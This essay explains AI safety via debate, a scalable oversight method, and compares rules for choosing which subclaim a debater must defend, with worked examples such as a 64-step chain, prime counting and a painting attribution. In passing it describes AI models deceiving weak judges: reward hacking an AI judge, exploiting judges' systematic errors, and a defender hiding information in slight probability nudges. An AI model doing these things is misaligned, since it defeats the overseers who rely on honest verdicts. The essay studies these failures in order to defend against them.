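# Which claims an AI debater should be forced to defend

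## How a debate narrows to one claim

Debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who has won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, set out the first version. Researchers count debate among the methods of scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback to a system that can do more than the people who supervise it.

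In the original game, both debaters see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one wins only if the other loses. The debaters aren't rewarded for honesty itself, so Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that's right, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

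Later designs mostly give the debaters different jobs. The defender makes an argument, and the challenger tries to show that it is wrong. Technical papers often call them Alice and Bob, or the prover and the estimator. Rewards also vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format in which the challenger may agree with the defender, and both can win.

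### Why the judge needs an opponent, and can't read everything

The obvious alternative to debate is to have a person rate each answer and train the system to get high ratings. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their debate research at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which will produce lazy and incorrect physics. A similar failure had already happened in a simulator, where an agent learned the wrong behaviour in three dimensions because it looked right in the flat video clip that the human evaluator saw.

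A second physicist, whose pay depends on exposing the first, makes the layperson's job easier. The layperson still can't do the physics, but may well be able to tell which physicist has the better argument in a specific disagreement. The summary that accompanied the original paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), likens this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. An opponent can also help an AI judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) reports that a model in training learns to fool an AI judge into giving it high rewards, and that adding an opponent reduces this. But Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped the weaker judge in only three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

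The volume of an AI's work can also make it hard to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying experts to read a whole contract closely to label one training example would be far too expensive. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical research agent that works for 12 hours in a sealed datacentre, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper.

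Software companies already face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from about 39% to about 21%. This is good evidence that people skip some of the reading when there is too much of it, but hardly evidence that the unread code was bad, since the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise.

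Debate uses human attention mostly during training. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate scheme, human raters judge questions while the two models learn to win. After deployment, the models still debate, but without human raters, and users trust the defender's output unless the challenger points out a flaw.

### From a pull request to a version number

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example of narrowing in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A developer wants to train a model to write large pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. The model that wrote the code defends it and a second model acts as the code reviewer, instead of an expert reviewing each pull request line by line.

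The challenger starts by claiming that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. The challenger disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, saying that the library does not behave as the defender claims. The defender points to the library's documentation. The challenger answers that the production system runs a version of the library that differs from the documentation. A human judge can now look up the version and settle the debate without understanding the pull request.

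The judge ends up knowing one fact about a library, without having checked the rest of the code. That fact can decide the debate only because of how the debaters arrived at it. If the version matches the documentation, the challenger's objection has failed, and a judge who believes the challenger would have raised a better objection if there were one can trust the rest of the code. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) as one debater having a tree in its head and the other moving through it to look for a leaf with a flaw. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident about the whole tree, though that confidence depends on how well the challenger searched.

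Debates do not narrow on their own. In their early trials with human debaters and free text, Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or ask new ones to take control of the conversation. The two sides often just repeated versions of the most compelling part of their case, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. The team therefore added rules that force the debate to narrow. The debaters settle on one claim, the next round concerns only that claim, and whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the whole debate. In the literature, making one part of an argument the subject of the next round is called recursion.

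### Argument trees

An argument that works this way has the shape of a tree. The disputed claim is at the top, and the subclaims that the defender offers to support it are below. Each subclaim has its own subclaims, and so on down to the leaves, which are claims small enough for the judge to check directly. If every claim splits into *q* subclaims (the width) and there are *d* levels of splitting (the depth), the tree has *q* to the power *d* leaves, so the number a judge would need to check them all grows very quickly with depth. A single debate follows one path from the top to one leaf. It takes *d* rounds, and the defender writes out only *q* subclaims in each round, so nobody needs to produce the full tree.

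Irving and colleagues require debaters to stick to the line of argument they have started. In their example, Alice proposes Alaska for a holiday and Bob proposes Bali. Alice can reply that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob can reply that the expedited service takes two weeks. But Alice loses if she changes her answer to Hawaii, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

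A tree also needs an aggregation rule, which fixes how the truth of a claim depends on the truth of its subclaims. The rule might require all the subclaims to be true (AND, the simplest rule) or most of them (majority). In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all parties agree on the rule before the debate starts, and the defender must say whether each subclaim is true or false. If those answers, combined under the rule, don't yield the claim being defended, the defender loses immediately.

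Suppose the top claim is false, but the defender's answers about the subclaims add up to it. Then at least one of those answers must be wrong, since correct answers would have yielded the correct result. The same reasoning applies to the subclaims beneath that wrong answer, and so on down to a leaf, where the judge can see the error. A false top claim therefore guarantees at least one path of wrong answers down to a leaf, but knowing that the path exists doesn't show where it is.

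### A chain of 64 steps and a pile of 99 studies

Most of what follows uses two examples. The first is a 64-step calculation whose result is right only if every step is right. Exactly one step, say step 39, is wrong, so the result is wrong.

Irving and colleagues point out that a long sequential argument like this one can become a shallow tree if the debater states the conclusion of the first half and the debate then goes into one of the halves. The example here uses quarters instead of halves. The defender states where the calculation stands after steps 16, 32, 48 and 64, which gives four subclaims: each block of 16 steps leads correctly from its stated starting point to its stated result. Each block splits into four blocks of four steps, and each of those into four single steps. The tree therefore has width 4 and depth 3, and the aggregation rule is AND throughout.

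In the first round, only one of the four blocks, steps 33 to 48, contains an error. If the debate moves into that block, the second round again offers three sound subclaims and one false one, steps 37 to 40. If the debate moves into those steps, the third round offers four single steps, and the judge checks step 39 and finds the mistake. The debaters have made 12 subclaims, and the judge has checked one step out of 64. But the judge finds the mistake only if the debate follows the false subclaim in all three rounds. If it goes into steps 1 to 16 in the first round, every later subclaim is true, the judge checks a correct step, and the defender wins with a wrong result.

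The second example adapts one from Li and colleagues. A conclusion, such as that a certain drug works, holds if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it. The defender says that 66 do. Each subclaim concerns one study, and for simplicity the judge can settle any study directly, so the tree is 99 wide and one level deep. The aggregation rule is majority, so the conclusion needs at least 50 sound, supporting studies.

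Here, 16 of the 66 studies could be worthless and the defender would still have the 50 needed for a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 studies really support it, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, whereas one bad subclaim is enough in the chain. The majority rule alone doesn't provide this margin. Li and colleagues also consider a defender who claims only 50 of the 99 studies, and there a single bad study overturns the conclusion, as in the chain. They use "sensitivity" to mean, roughly, how easily a few hidden errors can reverse a claim.

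### Four selection rules, and what to measure

Something has to settle which subclaim the defender must defend next. Call it the selection rule. The literature offers four main candidates.

- The challenger chooses, and attacks the subclaim that looks weakest.
- The defender has to answer for the cruxes, the claims whose reversal, with everything else fixed, would reverse the conclusion.
- Chance chooses, with weights that depend on how errors in the various subclaims could overturn the conclusion.
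- The defender chooses, after the challenger has put a probability on every subclaim, and has to show that the probability on the chosen one is too high or too low.

Ways of choosing subclaims differ in how likely the debate is to reach a false step when there is one. In the chain, the chance ranges from one in 64, if someone picks at random among four subclaims three times in a row, to certainty, if whoever chooses knows that step 39 is wrong. Repeating the debate with new choices raises the chance of catching the error at least once.

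It also takes more of the judge's time, so the number of claims the judge must check is a second measure. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to inspect. Suppose the 64 steps are elementary logical operations with two inputs each, and the defender has written out every result. The judge then needs only nine bits, six to identify the step the challenger disputes and three to read that step's stated result and its two inputs. The number of bits is a poor guide to how long a judge needs when the question is whether a contract clause is fair. Barnes and colleagues set a more practical target, that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

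The third measure is the computation each debater needs, which the original theory did not limit. Real models have limits, so a rule is of little use if an honest challenger can win only by doing vastly more work than the defender put into the argument. In the doubly-efficient paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the standard that the honest side should be able to win with not much more computation than it would take to solve the problem.

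The last risk is that a true argument loses. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, split the reliability of a debate into two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim wins with probability at least *c*, whatever the challenger does. Soundness means that a defender of a false claim wins against an honest challenger with probability at most *s*, whatever the defender does. The definition in the doubly-efficient paper puts *c* above one half and *s* below it, and repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap.

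It is easy to get one of these guarantees by giving up the other. A judge who rejects every argument never accepts a false one, but also rejects every true one. A more reasonable procedure could also reject a true conclusion, as in the example of the pile of studies. Suppose the defender is right about 65 of the 66 studies, the debate happens to narrow to the one it got wrong, and losing the last round means losing the debate. The defender then loses even though its conclusion is true and has 15 more studies supporting it than it needs.

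## Letting the opponent attack the weakest step

The oldest selection rule lets the challenger choose which claim the defender must defend. The case for this rule is that a defender of a false claim has to make every part of its argument hold up, including the parts that are there only to cover for other parts, while the challenger needs to find only one part that fails. The challenger also has a strong reason to look for it, because finding it wins the debate.

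In the game Irving and colleagues propose, a debater can win by exposing one bad argument, however many others the opponent has made, whereas a team in competitive debating loses marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. They expect some judges to find this rule unnatural. A judge who has heard one moving point and one weak point may go on believing the moving one after the weak one is refuted. But if debaters had to answer everything, the debate would grow as large as the argument tree.

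Irving and colleagues also tried the idea informally on a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie has to fit the surrounding facts, so each one limits what Bob can say next, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to the judge. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play.

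The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. A judge trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the six pixels and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was only 74.4%, because the dishonest program could change its answer as the pixels were revealed. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tests the choice of evidence and not the harder problem of false statements.

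### PSPACE, and why one path can be enough

The rule's theoretical support comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They give the debaters unlimited computing power and work out which questions the judge can settle.

Alone, the judge can settle the problems in P, those that a polynomial-time program can solve. If a debater may hand over a solution for checking, the judge can settle the problems in NP. For example, filling in a very large sudoku may take far too long, but checking a completed grid is quick. When an opponent can reply, the defender wins if it has an opening statement that survives every possible reply. With a third statement, the defender needs an opening that leaves it a surviving answer to every reply. Each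 extra statement lets the judge settle a class of problems at least as large as the one before.

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. These include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of its state stays small.

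Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes shows how the challenger can expose a false answer by choosing which part of it to attack. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose the defender says there are 78,600. It must also say how many are below 500,000, which fixes its figure for the upper half. The two figures must add up to 78,600, so at least one is wrong. The challenger picks a wrong half, the defender splits it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that one number out of a million.

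As in the pull-request example, one check can settle the debate because the challenger chooses what gets checked. If the total is true and the defender answers honestly, any choice of halves leads to a number the defender has described correctly. If the total is false, the challenger has to identify the wrong half in each round. If only one number is misclassified, a challenger who chose halves by coin toss would find it in about one in a million debates.

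Working out which half is wrong can take a great deal of computation. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the judge would need only about 200 rounds of simple arithmetic, but the debaters would need about 2 to the power 100 steps with the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. But it means that, at least in principle, the judge's limits need not be the bottleneck.

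More recent theory reduces the judge's work further. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a stage after the debate. The defender writes out, step by step, how a conscientious judge would work through the whole transcript, and the challenger points to one step that does not follow. The real judge checks only this step. For any problem that polynomial-length debate can settle, the judge then needs to inspect a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, about 20 for an input of a million bits. Checking at random would not reduce this much further, since a question that depends on every bit of its input still needs nearly that many. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether they hold without it.

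### Three meanings of "weakest"

"Attack the weakest step" could mean attacking the step most likely to be false, the step easiest to show false to this particular judge, or the earliest false step. The difference matters a good deal when the challenger is unsure and the judge knows little, but it hardly matters in the prime-counting game, because there the challenger knows everything and the judge never errs.

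Suppose a defender argues that an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. The argument has three steps: the steel is of a certain grade, a girder of that steel can bear 12 tonnes, and the bridge has four such girders, which together can bear 48 tonnes. The challenger doubts all three steps.

| Step | Challenger's probability that it is false | Chance of convincing the judge if it is false | Chance of winning by attacking it |
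|---|---|---|---|
| Grade of the steel | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Load per girder | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Number of girders | 60% | 95% | 57% |

The load per girder is the step most likely to be false, because the challenger thinks the defender used a formula outside its proper range. But the judge is not an engineer and would struggle to follow that objection. The girder count is the easiest step to show false, because anyone can count girders in a photograph. If all three steps later turn out to be wrong, the earliest false step is the grade of the steel, which the challenger thought was probably fine.

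A challenger trained to win will attack the claim about the girders. This is usually harmless, because the argument fails if any step is false. It becomes a problem when a true step looks false. If the judge has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting some correct claim about welds, that claim is a better target than any of the three in the table, because the challenger is rewarded for winning whether or not the step it attacks is actually false.

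Attacking the earliest false step has its own advantage, because it commits the attacker to accepting everything before that step. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8, on page 1729, contains the first mistake. If Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, she can't retreat by rejecting the theorem, then whatever supports the theorem, and so on. The judge only has to decide whether the lemma follows from premises both sides accept. Irving and colleagues think a judge who knows basic mathematics could sometimes do this without knowing what the words mean, though they admit that readers may feel uneasy about it.

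### Halving the disputed stretch

For ordinary computation, there is a way to find such a step without anyone judging what looks weak. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a customer with a weak computer who pays several cloud servers to run the same long program and can't repeat the work. The customer gets the correct answer "as long as even a single server is honest" (*Refereed delegation of computation*, the 2013 journal version).

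Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the method for two servers and a referee.

1. Both servers run the program and send the referee a fingerprint of the computer's final state, meaning everything in its memory. If the fingerprints match, there is nothing to dispute.
2. If they differ, the referee asks for fingerprints of the state halfway through. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half. If they don't, it lies in the first.
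3. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step remains, with agreement about the state before it and disagreement about the state after it.
4. One server supplies the few pieces of memory that this step reads or changes. The referee runs the step. If the result matches the fingerprint which that server gave, the server wins, and otherwise it loses.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole state. Nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash, so sending the hash commits a server to a single state without the referee having to read it. The hash is built as a Merkle tree, which lets a server prove what one memory cell contains without sending the rest of the state.

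In the 64-step chain, the servers agree about the start and disagree about the result. The referee asks for the state after step 32, where they agree, then after steps 48 and 40, where they disagree, then after 36 and 38, where they agree, and finally after 39, where they disagree. These six rounds isolate step 39, which the referee runs. A million-step chain takes about 20 rounds, and the referee still runs only one step. Splitting the 64-step chain into quarters needed only three rounds, but the challenger had four subclaims to choose from in each round.

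Halving works so well because the honest server has its own copy of every intermediate state, so it can compare fingerprints instead of judging which steps are weak. To have those copies, it must have done the whole computation. Settling the dispute takes the servers somewhat more work beyond that, while the referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory.

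Canetti and colleagues also built a prototype of this method, called Quin, for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. Several blockchain projects use similar disputes to move heavy computation off the blockchain, where every participant would otherwise have to repeat it. If anyone can join such a system, a cheat can register under many names and make an honest party refute each false claim separately, a problem that doesn't arise in a two-sided debate. Nehab and Teixeira arrange the claims in a tournament, so that the number of disputes an honest party must win grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents.

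The method depends on two honest servers getting exactly the same result. *Verde* (2025) applies it to training machine-learning models, where honest servers can get different results, and uses a special library of operations to make the computation reproducible. *Verde* also needs at least one honest trainer, so it fails if the trainers collude or share a fault, for instance because they all rent the same data centre.

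Human judgement is harder to reproduce than arithmetic. Irving and colleagues warned that halving fails when the steps involve chance, because a dishonest defender can choose the random outcomes. For example, if a process tosses a fair coin 64 times, the defender can report 64 heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so the challenger has no single step to attack, even though the chance of tossing 64 heads in a row is 1 in 2^64.

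### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* was an attempt to deal with both problems, the unlimited computing power and the randomness. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The honest side has to be able to win within these limits even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

In the version without randomness, the defender writes out every step of its work, the challenger names one step, and the judge checks that step against the earlier results it uses. Halving is unnecessary because the challenger chooses from the full list. The defender writes 64 results for the 64-step chain, where halving would have required six intermediate states, and a million results for a chain of a million steps.

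Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to steps that depend on human judgement, where two careful people might give different answers. They treat each step as a yes-or-no question, and the debate goes through the steps in order.

1. The defender states the probability that the answer to the next question is yes, given the earlier answers it depends on.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two and drop any whole number. If what is left is no larger than the stated probability, the answer is yes. As long as one side's number is truly random, the other can't steer the result.
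3. The challenger either lets the step stand or stops the debate and disputes the stated probability.
4. If the challenger stops, the judge collects many independent answers to the disputed question, for example from human raters. The defender loses if the share of yes answers is too far from the probability it stated, and wins if it is close enough.
5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last answer in the transcript is the verdict.

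The full protocol also questions separate copies of the debaters to get the random numbers, so the defender can no longer pick 64 heads. It has to say that each toss has a 50% chance of heads and then accept whatever comes up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. The defender leaves one study out and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. If the challenger disputes this estimate, human raters examine the study. They are testing how well the defender predicted human judgement, so the defender wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw, but can lose if all of them do. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that when an argument rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, debaters should state their confidence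 in each piece. An opponent can then attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

The challenger is supposed to stop at the first step where the defender's probability is clearly wrong. The "weakest" step in this protocol is therefore the earliest clearly wrong one, and the judge takes all the answers before it as given. If the challenger stops at a sound step, the raters will probably confirm the defender's figure and the challenger will lose the whole debate.

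An honest defender of a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest defender of a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of around 65 independent repetitions would raise the chance of a correct verdict to about 95%. The number of human judgements depends on *K*, which limits how strongly small changes in people's answers affect the result, and not on the length of the transcript as such. If every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result can shift by at most *K* points.

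How strict this condition is depends on the argument. Suppose a conclusion passes only if 64 separate judgements all come out yes. If each does so with probability 99%, the conclusion passes about 53% of the time. At 98%, it passes only about 27% of the time. A one-point change in the probability of each judgement therefore shifts the result by 25 points, so *K* is at least 25. The judge's work grows with the square of *K*, so for an argument of *T* steps the scheme saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

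With the numbers used in the proof, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step. The proof shows that this number stays fixed as the transcript gets longer, but a practical version would have to accept a much looser tolerance. In the caffeine example, a few dozen raters could distinguish 75% from 40%, but not 75% from 74%.

The other large drawback is that the defender must write out its whole argument in steps that a careful person could check, given enough time, and an honest challenger must go through all of them. This rules out the enormous argument trees that make the PSPACE result striking, where the debaters only ever write down one path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the restriction because honest debaters with limited computing power can run into obfuscated arguments, whose flaw they can't locate. The defender may still come up with its own plan, as long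 as it also writes a justification that a person could in principle verify.

A defender can still vary its stated probabilities within the tolerance. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied a defender that nudges them slightly, always too little for a challenger to win by objecting. The defender still wins its debates and the verdicts are still correct, but the pattern of nudges can carry information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the challenger should also look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which limits how much information gets through but makes more work for the judge. Their result is about what a transcript can convey besides its verdict, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee about the verdict.

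### A judge who never errs

All these results rely on the judge getting the last step right, or at least right on average. Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects to the PSPACE analogy on this ground. The analogy assumes that the human is short of time but otherwise perfect, and will recognise a bad argument once given the relevant information. Demski imagines a person who asks an AI for a short delivery route and approves any proposal that contains words like "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. This deliberately silly example shows why even one statement from a debater may not give the judge the power of NP, because the debater will offer the most convincing solution, which need not be correct.

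Demski is also uneasy about what the judge takes on trust. In the prime-counting game, the judge accepts the count for every half that the challenger didn't dispute, which makes sense only if at least one debater is honest. He would prefer a judge who weighs each claim on its merits. His defense of debate instead assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. The later rounds then correct the judge's mistakes. On this view, debate may let people reliably answer questions in NP, but Demski doubts the argument that it extends to PSPACE, because error correction uses up the extra rounds.

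The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that he takes the analogy as a guide to how far debate could amplify a judge's abilities, and that it was never meant to prove anything about safety in messy situations. He also suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", with no reward or a split reward for the debaters, which he thought would restore the power of NP after one statement. Demski answered that this doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong. Shah later said he saw why a single statement might fall short, but maintained that his argument works if the judge always asks for the best defeater before accepting a claim.

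Shah also explained that debate requires a correct answer to have some tree of subclaims that a person can check one node at a time. The debaters must be able to find this tree, but the person need not. This requirement is weaker than in some related proposals, where people have to break the question down themselves, and that is a point in favour of letting capable debaters choose the path.

Demski and Shah argued longest about scoring. Demski had proposed giving a debater one point for an apparently decisive defeater and taking two from the debater who suffered it, so that a beaten debater would concede. He feared that in a zero-sum game the loser would keep giving dishonest replies in the hope of having the last word. Shah answered that if every argument, honest or dishonest, has a reply that convinces the judge, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing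 in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. But if honest arguments eventually reach a point that has no convincing reply, and the debate is long enough to get there, he said, honesty wins under the ordinary rules too. Demski conceded that his scoring rule helped only under odd assumptions that would make debate look hopeless anyway, and Shah conceded that defeaters alone don't guarantee the kind of tree he had described.

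Demski still hoped that honest defeaters are easier to find than dishonest ones, even if a clever enough debater could always find both. This is close to the original claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but it depends on the judge as well as the debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the same doubt, that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are too complex for the judge to reason about.

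Letting the challenger choose which step to attack helps an honest challenger expose a false step, but it also lets a dishonest one target a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. Suppose all 64 steps of the chain are correct, but the judge has a mistaken belief that would make them reject step 12. Checking one step at random would reject the sound result one time in 64. A dishonest challenger who knows about the mistake can steer the debate to step 12 and win every time.

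Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes among several judges, choosing judges who are less prone to believe what they want to believe, and giving instructions that encourage better judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use repeated sampling to deal with raters who disagree at random, but they list as an open problem what happens when raters are wrong about some fixed set of questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* requires the whole procedure for consulting people to be safe despite both noise and systematic error. Adding raters will cancel out individual slips but won't remove a mistake that most people share, which a challenger can learn to exploit over many debates.

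## Requiring a defence of the claims that decide the outcome

A challenger who can attack any step may attack one that makes no difference. In the pile of 99 studies, a defender with 15 good studies to spare could lose the debate over a single bad one. A different selection rule requires the defender to answer an attack only if the answer could change the result. The judge then needs a way to identify those attacks, a problem that researchers in formal argumentation, a field between logic and AI, have worked on for about three decades.

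### Arguments as a network of attacks

Most of this research builds on *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which proposed ignoring the content of arguments and considering only which ones attack which. Dung started from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and developed a theory for determining who has the last word when many arguments attack each other.

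Suppose a museum wants to know who painted a picture.

- A: The painting is by a certain Dutch artist who died in 1675.
- B, which attacks A: It contains Prussian blue, a pigment that nobody made before the 1700s.
- C, which attacks B: The blue appears only in a patch that a restorer repainted.
- D, which also attacks A: The signature does not match the artist's other signatures.
- E, which attacks D: His signature varied a good deal.
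- F, which also attacks D: A dealer added the signature after his death.

In Dung's terms, a set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set makes an argument acceptable if the set attacks all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free set is admissible if it makes all its own members acceptable, which means roughly that someone could hold all of these arguments at once and answer every objection. A semantics is a rule for choosing the arguments a reasonable person should accept, and an extension is the set it chooses.

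The grounded semantics is the most cautious. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, here C, E and F, then adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by the set so far. This adds A, because C attacks B, and E and F both attack D. Nothing else qualifies, since nothing attacks the attackers of B and D, so the grounded extension is {A, C, E, F} and the attribution stands. In symbols, if Acc(S) is the set of arguments that S makes acceptable, the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which Acc(S) = S.

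A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. No admissible set can contain B, because C attacks B and nothing attacks C. D is excluded for the same kind of reason. The remaining four arguments don't conflict and together answer every attack, so {A, C, E, F} is also the only preferred extension.

Now the challenger finds a new argument, which might be G or H. G attacks C on the grounds that a sample from an untouched part of the canvas also contains the pigment. H attacks E on the grounds that all the artist's dated signatures from those years look alike.

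| Situation | Nothing attacks these | Added next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arguments | C, E, F | A | A stands |
| G attacks C | E, F, G | B | A falls |
| H attacks E | C, F, H | A | A stands |

G overturns the attribution, because C was the only answer to B. H does not, because F still defeats D. So the defender has to defend C, but can leave E undefended.

The two semantics give different answers when arguments attack each other in a circle. In a well-known example that Dung uses, Richard Nixon was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and the grounded extension is empty. The same could happen with the painting if the laboratory that found the pigment also disputed the restorer's account, so that B and C attacked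 each other. The grounded extension would then shrink to {E, F}. The preferred extensions would be {A, C, E, F}, where the attribution stands, and {B, E, F}, where it fails. Whether the defender has done enough then depends on whether the judge wants an argument that belongs to some defensible position or one that every reasonable person must accept.

### Who has to answer whom

Grounded semantics can also be stated as a two-player game, as Prakken (2001) does in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*. The defender opens with the argument in dispute. The challenger replies with any argument that attacks the defender's last one. The defender must reply with an argument that attacks the challenger's last one and is not attacked by it in return. A player who has no legal move loses. The opening argument counts as proved if the defender has a strategy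 that wins against every line of attack.

In the original version of the painting example, the challenger can answer A with B, and the defender replies with C. The challenger has no answer to C and loses. If the challenger begins with D instead, the defender can reply with either E or F, and the challenger loses again. The defender needs only one reply to each attack, so it never needs both E and F.

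The game puts the burden of proof on the defender. The defender may not use C against B, because B also attacks C, and so the defender loses. The challenger could use an argument of the same strength, because it only has to cast doubt. The challenger therefore wins ties, which matches grounded semantics, where A is not accepted.

An argument game is only a method of calculation. *Argumentation without arguments* (2010) warns against confusing it with a system for real dialogue, because its two players are just metaphors. In the game, all the arguments exist from the start, and a proof has to cover every possible line of attack. In a real dispute, people introduce new information as they go along, forget good replies and choose bad ones.

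Prakken shows that this can let the wrong side win a debate that seems sensible. Suppose the defender answers the objection about the pigment by producing the restorer's notebook, and the notebook also describes the painting as a copy. The challenger now has a better objection to A. But if each player may reply only once to each move, the challenger has already used its reply to A. The defender wins, even though the statements on record no longer support the attribution. A debate that moves into one subclaim and never returns has the same weakness whenever evidence about that subclaim also bears on a claim higher up the tree.

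### When a move is relevant

Prakken's solution is to let both players return to any earlier point in the dispute, as long as the move is relevant. To define relevance, he gives every move a status. A move is "in" if all its replies are "out", and "out" if at least one reply is "in". A move with no replies is therefore "in". A new move is relevant if it changes the status of the opening claim.

Suppose the challenger attacks A with D and the defender answers D with E, so A is in. The challenger then attacks E with H. This attack is relevant because it puts E out, D in and A out. Instead of defending E, the defender can answer D with F, which puts D out and A back in. Any attack on E after that is irrelevant. Whether an attack is relevant therefore depends on what else the defender has already said.

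Prakken proves that, under this requirement, a defender wins only if their claim follows from the information in the dispute. He also proves that a defender whose claim does follow can win if no new information comes in. But the debate becomes less orderly, because the players can jump between branches.

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) extends the rules to dialogues in which people also ask for reasons, concede points and withdraw claims. The guarantees then also require the players to have put forward every relevant counterargument that their combined statements make possible, which human debaters often won't have done.

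In Prakken's example, the burden of proof moves back and forth between two speakers. Paul says his car is safe, and Olga asks why. Paul is losing until he answers. When he says it has an airbag, the burden passes to Olga, who cites newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause. One of them is winning at every point, even if neither has conceded anything.

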